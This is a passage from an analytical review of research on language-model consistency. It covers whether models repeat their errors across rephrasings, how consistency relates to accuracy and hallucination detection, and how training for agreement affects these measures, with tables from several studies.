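Unknowledgeable consistency levels off in larger models. LLaMA's knowledgeable consistency rose from 69% to 73% over the same range of sizes, so the larger models became more consistent mainly on facts they can answer correctly.

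Each model has its own set of unknown facts, so the plateau doesn't show that LLaMA 13B and LLaMA 65B handle any given fact the same way. The set probably also shrinks as models get larger. LLaMA 7B got 67% of the original templates right, so at most a third of the facts were unknown to it, and repeated errors on those facts made up at most about 16% of all pairs. The same calculation gives at most about 13% for LLaMA 65B.

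The two Atlas models repeat themselves most on unknown facts, perhaps because of the Wikipedia passages they retrieve. Hagström and colleagues ranked the candidate answers by how often each appeared in the passages, from 0 for the most frequent to 1 for the least. Atlas-base's answers averaged 0.06 when two phrasings got the same answer and 0.19 when they didn't. So the model tends to be more consistent when it picks a name that is common in the passages, and that name can be wrong. However, these ranks cover all facts, not just the unknown ones.

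### Do more consistent models repeat more mistakes?

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, scored consistency separately for correct and wrong answers in 26 models released between 2022 and 2024. Their 3,000 main questions came from existing question sets based on Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen the facts in training. They tested each answer as follows:

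1. The model answers an open question, rightly or wrongly.
2. A version of GPT-3.5 writes 20 answers that are similar to the model's but different from it.
3. The model answers 20 multiple-choice versions of the question. Each offers its original answer, three of the alternatives picked at random, and "unsure".
4. The consistency score is the share of the 20 checks in which the model picks its original answer again.

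A model that chose at random would score 20%.

To combine accuracy with consistency, Zheng and colleagues propose a "net consistently correct rate", or NCCR:

NCCR = (share of questions answered correctly × consistency of correct answers) − (share answered wrongly × consistency of wrong answers)

The two shares may not add up to 100%, because a model can also decline to answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 60.7% of the questions correctly with a consistency of 87.1%, and 30.4% wrongly with a consistency of 61.8%. Its NCCR is therefore 52.9% − 18.8%, or 34.1%. The table gives results for five of the models with no worked examples in the prompt.

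| Model | Correct | Wrong | Consistency when correct | Consistency when wrong | NCCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.7% | 30.4% | 87.1% | 61.8% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.5% | 27.9% | 92.9% | 76.8% | 30.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 46.9% | 28.4% | 83.4% | 58.1% | 22.6% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.7% | 43.9% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 19.0% | 37.1% | 92.4% | 81.9% | −12.8% |

All 26 models were more consistent when they were right than when they were wrong. But models that were more consistent on their correct answers also tended to be more consistent on their wrong ones (correlation 0.81), and both kinds of consistency rose with model size. Gemma 7B Instruct is the extreme case in the table. It chose its wrong answers again 82% of the time, and it had nearly twice as many wrong answers as correct ones.

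Part of the correlation may come from the test's format. A small model that handles multiple-choice questions badly will often fail to pick its own answer again, whether that answer was right or wrong. LLaMA 7B chose its correct answers again only 37% of the time, which suggests that it struggled with the multiple-choice task. The correlation also depends on the prompt. It fell to 0.51 when Zheng and colleagues added four worked examples, two of which had the answer "unsure".

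These figures are not comparable with the scores for known and unknown facts, because Zheng and colleagues sort questions by the model's original answer alone. If a model gets a fact wrong in the original wording but right in another, Elazar and colleagues would count the fact as known, while Zheng and colleagues would count it among the wrong answers. The studies also test consistency differently. One checks whether the model picks its earlier answer from a list of five, and the other checks whether it produces the same answer again in reply to a new phrasing.

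*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports the same link between consistency and error in newer models, using a third kind of consistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after adjustment for accuracy on a medical benchmark.

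This held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. The sample was also small, with only ten models. The link weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of their 12 tests, which checks whether a model endorses a correct answer that it has supported with incomplete reasoning. A model that approves of almost anything would do well on many such tests, so the score may partly reflect a tendency to approve answers.

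### What a consistency filter lets through

If models repeat many of their errors, keeping only repeated answers will leave those errors in. Zhang and colleagues put 800 financial questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results show how well such a filter works on recent models. They obtained 23,170 observations, each covering one question and one type of alteration. The filter keeps the observations with a consistency of at least 0.8.

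| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The 1,213 errors that pass the filter are the 60% of all errors mentioned earlier. About 90% of all observations pass, so the filter removes errors disproportionately. An answer below the cut-off is nearly six times as likely to be wrong as one above it, and filtering lowers the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But it also removes almost two correct answers for every wrong one.

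Zhang and colleagues report that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Their other figures suggest that the true share is about 96%, because about 1,170 of the 1,213 errors still passed when they raised the cut-off from 0.8 to a perfect score of 1. For multiple-choice questions, the score is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. The model normally answers each question four times, once in its original form and three times in altered versions. If three answers match and one differs, the score is 0.59, so only four identical answers can reach 0.8. The 22.3% of errors not counted as identical comes to 271 cases, exactly the number of consistent errors in the one dataset with free-text answers, so the check for identical answers probably didn't work on free text.

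The gap in the scale also affects the paper's conclusion that the errors are not borderline cases. The paper's evidence is that raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 1 removed few errors. But multiple-choice questions with four answers can't score between 0.6 and 1, so moving the cut-off within that range has no effect on them.

A model can also repeat an error when it is asked the same question in the same words. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, recorded 16 answers to each question, one from greedy decoding and 15 with some randomness. If the greedy answer was wrong and the other 15 all had the same meaning as it, they called it a "self-consistent error". They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly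 more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of hallucination detector, which try to flag wrong answers without an answer key. The table shows how well each separated wrong answers from correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each range covers four models and two sets of questions.

| What the detector uses | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
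|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning across repeated answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result in the first row follows almost directly from the definition, because that detector flags answers that vary and Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. It can do worse than chance because some correct answers vary, and so look more suspicious than the errors. The other rows are more informative because none of those three detectors compares repeated answers, yet all of them did worse on self-consistent errors. Even a model's internal state seems to distinguish these errors from correct answers less clearly than it does other errors.

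A second model can help detect self-consistent errors if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's internal state. Combining its score with the original classifier's raised detection performance on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Some of the improvement may come from using a more capable model. When they used Qwen 2.5 72B to check Qwen 2.5 7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's classifier.

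Zhang and colleagues are less hopeful about getting a second opinion from another model. Of the 4,264 observations shared by their two models, both were consistently wrong on 159, while the study expected about 45 if their errors were independent. Some overlap beyond chance is likely even without a shared cause, because some questions are hard for both models. The two studies also count different things. Tan and colleagues looked for the same wrong answer to open questions, while most of Zhang and colleagues' financial questions were multiple-choice and had only a few wrong answers to choose from.

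Changing the context of a question might also expose errors that a model would otherwise repeat. Wu and colleagues put a neutral sentence on a related topic before each question, such as a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compare the model's answers with and without the extra sentence, and treat stability as a measure of credibility. On the same scale from chance to perfect, this measure scored 0.917 on arithmetic problems and 0.823 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.861 and 0.792 for agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question.

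The improvement is modest, and the new measure scored only 0.597 on high-school statistics. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions in this benchmark to which models tend to give stable but wrong answers, which they call "biased". They also use the benchmark to argue that newer models are becoming "progressively more credible". But stability barely separates right answers from wrong ones on these questions, so the trend is weak evidence that newer models are more truthful.

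### Should wrong answers vary?

Zheng and colleagues list inconsistency on wrong answers among their criteria for a reliable model. They reason that a model that has learned a fact puts most of its probability on one answer. If it hasn't learned the fact, it spreads the probability over many answers, and a small change in the prompt can change which one it gives. Users can then take varying answers as a sign that the model hasn't learned the fact.

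Models were also given 3,000 questions whose answers they could not have learned, about future events, such as who will lead a country in 2040, or people with invented names. GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated its wrong answers to these questions only 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice, compared with 62% for its wrong answers to the main questions. Of the 25 models with results for both sets, 24 were more consistent in their wrong answers to the main questions. So models' answers tend to vary when they have no relevant knowledge. Their more consistent errors on the main questions may come from something they picked up in training, such as a common misconception or a link between two names.

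In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) argue that matching wrong answers are stronger evidence than matching correct ones that a model draws on one representation of a fact across languages and wordings. To test whether GPT-3.5 does this, they had it translate questions from English into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, or paraphrase them in English, and then answer both versions. In their illustration, a model wrongly names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. A model could learn the correct answer separately from texts in each language, but it is less likely to learn the same mistake from both.

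Matching errors can be much stronger evidence than matching correct answers that a model uses one store of facts for different languages. Suppose a model stores its facts separately for each language, gets 80% of them right in each, and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers. Its English and German answers will both be correct for 64% of facts (0.8 × 0.8), but they will be the same wrong answer for only 0.4% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10). With one shared store, the figures are 80% and 20%. Sharing therefore makes a matching correct answer 1.25 times as likely and a matching error 50 times as likely.

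The argument is weaker when one wrong answer is much more likely than the others. If each fact in the example had only one possible wrong answer, the separate stores would produce matching errors for 4% of facts, and a match would be only five times as likely with a shared store as with separate ones. Marrakesh may be such an answer, since it is a famous Moroccan city in any language.

GPT-3.5 was always less consistent when its original answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues would welcome this result, but Ohmer and colleagues take it as a sign that the model learned some of its correct answers separately for each version of a question. Random variation doesn't fully explain the gap in consistency between right and wrong answers, because the gap was smaller when Ohmer and colleagues asked the same English question twice. The model also usually did better on facts about a country when asked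 in that country's language. For instance, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across the languages.

Both positions can be right because they address different questions. Ohmer and colleagues ask how a model stores what it has learned, and the same error repeated across rewordings can be good evidence of a unified representation, even though its content is false. Zheng and colleagues ask whether a user can rely on the model, and an error is harder to catch when every rewording produces it.

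Variation in wrong answers also doesn't help a user who asks only once. That user is misled just as much by a wrong answer that would have changed on a second attempt as by a stable one. Yet if a model is wrong on 30% of questions, cutting the consistency of its wrong answers from 60% to 20% raises its NCCR by 12 points, even if it gives no more correct answers. Admitting ignorance would help every user, and it would raise the NCCR more, since a question the model declines to answer adds nothing to its share of wrong answers.

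## What happens to these measures when a model is made more consistent?

Training a model to give every phrasing the same answer raises its consistency whether that answer is right or wrong. In the earlier five-fact example, fact B got the correct answer once and the wrong answer X three times, while fact C got the correct answer three times and X once. Suppose that training makes the model settle on one answer for each of these two facts and changes nothing else. If C settles on the correct answer, B can still go either way:

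| | Before training | B settles on X | B settles on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall consistency | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Knowledgeable consistency | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Strict knowledgeable consistency | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Unknowledgeable consistency | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Any-phrasing accuracy | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy over phrasings | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| All-phrasing accuracy | 20% | 40% | 60% |

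The overall, knowledgeable and strict scores are the same whether the model loses fact B or learns to answer it reliably. Even the strict score doesn't reflect the loss, because B drops out of the known group. All-phrasing accuracy doubles even when the model loses B, because of C. Only the fall in any-phrasing accuracy shows that the model used to get one more fact right.

The rule that always gives the most common object is the limiting case. Even its strict score is 100%, because if it gets a fact right once, it gets it right every time.

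Researchers who have tried to make models more consistent do not appear to have computed knowledgeable and unknowledgeable consistency afterwards. They mostly report accuracy and some overall measure of agreement, and these figures sometimes narrow the range in which the two missing scores could fall.

### The 2021 consistency loss

Elazar and colleagues continued training BERT-base with a "consistency loss", a penalty for disagreement between phrasings. The loss compares the probabilities that the model assigns to all the candidate answers under different phrasings. Counting the phrasings whose top answers differ would not guide training, because a tiny change to a network usually leaves its top answer the same.

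Suppose a model completes "*Homeland* originally aired on ___" with Showtime at 60% probability and HBO at 40%, and completes "*Homeland* premiered on ___" with the reverse. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Because the result depends on which set comes first, Elazar and colleagues used a loss that adds the divergences in both directions for every pair of phrasings of a fact. In the example, the loss would fall to zero if the model gave Showtime 90% and HBO 10% for both phrasings, but also if it gave the reverse for both.

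They added this to BERT's ordinary training task, which is to predict hidden words:

total loss = λ × consistency loss + ordinary loss

Here λ sets the weight of the consistency loss. The text for the ordinary task came from the same phrasings, presumably with the correct objects filled in, so this is the part of the training that favors correct answers. Elazar and colleagues also used all-phrasing accuracy on three further relations to pick the best version of the model.

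They trained on only three relations (a work's original language, what something is named after, and the network that first aired a series) and tested on 25 others. The last column below is consistency minus all-phrasing accuracy, which gives the share of pairs that match on facts the model does not always answer correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | All-phrasing accuracy | Other matches |
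|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no further training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% | 30.8% |
| Both losses, whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Ordinary loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% | 71.7% |
| Most common object | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% | 75.6% |

With both losses, consistency rose by 5.8 points and all-phrasing accuracy by 5.9, while the share of other matches barely moved. The extra agreement therefore comes from facts that the model now answers correctly under every phrasing. When Elazar and colleagues used the ordinary loss alone, consistency rose by 2.7 points, nearly half as much.

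Training with the consistency loss alone produced the highest consistency of any trained version and the lowest accuracy, which was lower than that of the rule that ignores the subject. If the other phrasings were no more accurate than the original template, at most 17% of all pairs agreed on a correct answer, and at least 79% of the matching pairs agreed on a wrong one. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the ordinary training keeps the model from forgetting what it had learned.

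The paper reports the split between known and unknown facts only for models without this extra training. The training used no facts from the 25 test relations, so the newly reliable facts were probably already known under some phrasing. But without any-phrasing accuracy for the trained model, it is unclear how many other facts dropped out of the known group, as fact B did.

The gain did not carry over to a different task. When Elazar and colleagues trained the more consistent model to answer questions about a passage, it did no better than ordinary BERT on the original or the paraphrased questions.

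### Rewarding agreement in newer models

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports the same collapse in MedGemma-4B, a newer and much larger model that answers questions about medical images. After training with a two-way KL loss on pairs of paraphrased yes-or-no questions, the model answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

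They then added a second loss that penalises wrong answers to either version of the question. On 158 questions about chest X-rays, the share of pairs with conflicting answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 82.3%, but that change was not statistically significant.

Some pairs of conflicting answers probably became pairs of wrong answers. If the model was equally accurate on both versions of a question, the share of pairs with two wrong answers equals the error rate minus half the conflict rate. By this estimate, that share rose from 8.5% to 15.5%. On a second set of 250 questions, the estimate stayed at about 27%, while the share of pairs with two correct answers rose from about 60% to 66%. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report separate scores for known and unknown questions, though that split would mean little for yes-or-no answers.

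Rewarding a model only for agreeing with itself does not always ruin its accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a method for models that retrieve passages before answering. During training, the model writes several answers to each of six paraphrases of a question. Each answer is rewarded for sharing words with the answers to the other paraphrases, and can also be rewarded for matching the correct answer. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 3B on trivia questions. "Exact" counts answers identical to the listed answer, and "contains" counts answers that include it. A second model judged consistency.

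| Reward | Exact | Contains | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

When agreement was the only reward, exact matches rose by 9.5 points, but answers that contained the correct one rose by only 1 point. The model seems mostly to have learned to write its answers in the expected form. With both rewards, answers that contained the correct one rose by 10 points.

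A model could also earn the agreement reward by giving one answer to every question, as MedGemma did. The trained model may have avoided this because the retrieved passages contained the answer, so the answer most of its attempts gave was often correct. For questions that call for long answers, where training used no accuracy reward, the researchers added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The judged accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 74% to 78% on one set of these questions and fell from 61% to 59% on another. Consistency rose on both.

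The paper warns that "consistency is not correctness" and that a system that is consistently wrong may seem more authoritative. But it does not separate questions the model can answer from those it cannot. The agreement reward is the same for both, so training may also have made the model repeat more of its errors on the second kind.

### Training on difficult rewordings

A model can also become more consistent by learning the correct answer to many wordings, with no reward for agreement at all. *Hallucination-R1* applies this idea to paraphrases chosen for their difficulty. The reward goes to the model that writes the paraphrases, not to the one that answers them:

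1. The writer, a small Qwen model, first earns rewards for paraphrases that keep the meaning of a question but vary in wording.
2. It then earns rewards when a question-answering model that got the original question right gets the paraphrase wrong. A paraphrase that changes the meaning earns nothing.
3. Another model, Qwen3 8B, trains on the resulting paraphrases, each paired with the correct answer.

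The paraphrases are hard even for much stronger models. Of the questions GPT-5 answered correctly in the SimpleQuestions set, 26% had at least one wrong answer across five paraphrases. For the small model used in training, the figure was 87%.

To test Qwen3 8B, the researchers used four models to generate eight paraphrases each per question and kept those that preserved the meaning. The table shows accuracy before and after training for paraphrases from two of the four models. The training questions came from SimpleQuestions, while PopQA is a separate set.

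| Questions and paraphrase writer | Every paraphrase | Average | Any paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 21.2% → 26.4% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 21.6% → 26.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA, Hallucination-R1 | 3.8% → 8.1% | 14.3% → 17.0% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1% → 10.6% | 15.9% → 17.9% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

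All-phrasing accuracy rose and any-phrasing accuracy fell with all four writers on both sets of questions. The known group therefore shrank, as it does when the model settles on X for fact B. The model may have answered some of the lost questions correctly only by lucky guesses.

*Hallucination-R1* reports neither pairwise consistency nor the split, but its accuracy figures put limits on the strict score. In the first row of the table, the share of known questions the model got right under every paraphrase rose from 16% before training to 48% after it, and average accuracy on known questions rose from about 55% to 74%. If every question kept all eight paraphrases, the strict score was at most 45% before training and at least 59% after it. The shrinking of the known group would by itself explain a rise of at most 4 points, so most of the improvement must come from more reliable answers. Unknowledgeable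 consistency could have risen or fallen, since none of the three accuracy measures shows whether wrong answers match.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three models to check their own answers, using a prompt to restate a multiple-choice question in their own words, write a paraphrase, and verify that the same option is still correct. The training examples presumably contain the correct option, but the training does not reward agreement between separate answers.

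Choi asks each question in three wordings, each with eight orders of the answer options. For each question, Choi calculates the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings, then averages it over all questions. The consistency score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of this average, so a higher score means less variation. The table converts the scores back into percentage points of variation.

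| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | Variation | Maths: accuracy | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22 → 16 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26 → 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 16 → 14 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15 → 16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 14 → 13 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4 → 3 |

Llama became more consistent and less accurate on maths, while Mistral became more accurate and slightly less consistent. Consistency can rise while accuracy falls, or the reverse, because a question that a model always gets wrong has no variation. Before training, Mistral varied much less than Llama on maths, although it got only about a third of the answers right.

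Llama's large improvement in consistency is also partly due to how Choi selected the questions. Choi used only questions on which the untrained Llama got just one or two of the three wordings right under every order of the options. Almost any change to Llama would make it look more stable on questions chosen because its answers to them were unstable. Mistral and Qwen3, which Choi did not use to select the questions, improved less on general knowledge. The trained models also answered with the self-checking prompt and the untrained ones without it, so the prompt may account for some of the gains.

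XParaCon does not separate known from unknown questions or account for which wrong option a model picks, so it cannot show whether the trained models repeat the same mistakes more often.

### Asking the model to rephrase the question

Faghih and colleagues tried to narrow the reliability gap with a similar prompt and no training. They asked seven models to write several paraphrases of a question and then answer it with those paraphrases in context. The table shows the results on part of SimpleQA. The last column gives the share of attempted answers that were correct.

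| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
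| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

Faghih and colleagues count this as an improvement for six of the seven models, because the share of correct answers rose. But for five of those six, the share of wrong answers rose far more. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 51.3% of the questions with the ordinary prompt and only 19.4% after paraphrasing, and it gave about nine additional wrong answers for every additional correct one. The sixth, GPT-4.1, gave more correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o, the seventh model, gave fewer correct answers but was right more often when it answered.

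The experiment doesn't report a consistency score after self-paraphrasing or separate knowledgeable from unknowledgeable consistency. If self-paraphrasing recovers facts that a model already has, the extra correct answers should fall mainly on questions it had answered correctly in at least one other wording. Otherwise, many of them may be lucky guesses by a model that no longer declines to answer.

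### Giving every phrasing the same passages

Some inconsistency comes from the passages a model retrieves before it answers. Atlas runs a new search for each phrasing, and two phrasings of the same fact share only about half of their 20 passages on average. Hagström and colleagues removed this variation by giving the smaller Atlas model the same passages for every phrasing of a fact. For the town of Eibenstock, for example, every phrasing would get the passages that Atlas had found for "Eibenstock is located in ___". They also ran one test with passages about another subject of the same relation, such as Glencree, and one with passages picked at random.

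| Passages | Accuracy | Consistency | All-phrasing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search for each phrasing | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| Same relevant passages | 80% | 79% | 48% |
| Same passages, about another subject | 42% | 61% | 23% |
| Same random passages | 42% | 58% | 22% |
| No passages | 41% | 60% | 24% |

The relevant passages raised consistency by 5 points and all-phrasing accuracy by 6, so the extra agreement is again on facts that the model answers correctly under every phrasing. Accuracy may have stayed at 80% because it depends only on the original template. If the shared passages were the ones Atlas had found for that template, its answers there could not have changed.

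Irrelevant passages lowered all three scores to about the level of Atlas without any passages. Giving Atlas the same text for every phrasing is therefore not enough to make its answers agree. With the same relevant passages, about a fifth of the pairs still disagreed, so some of the inconsistency comes from how the model responds to the phrasing.

Hagström and colleagues report knowledgeable and unknowledgeable consistency separately for Atlas with its normal searches and without passages, but not for the tests with shared passages. Sharing passages across phrasings could help Atlas answer correctly more often on facts it already gets right under some phrasing. It could also turn a known fact into an unknown one, if the shared passages lack the answer and a search with a different phrasing would have found it.
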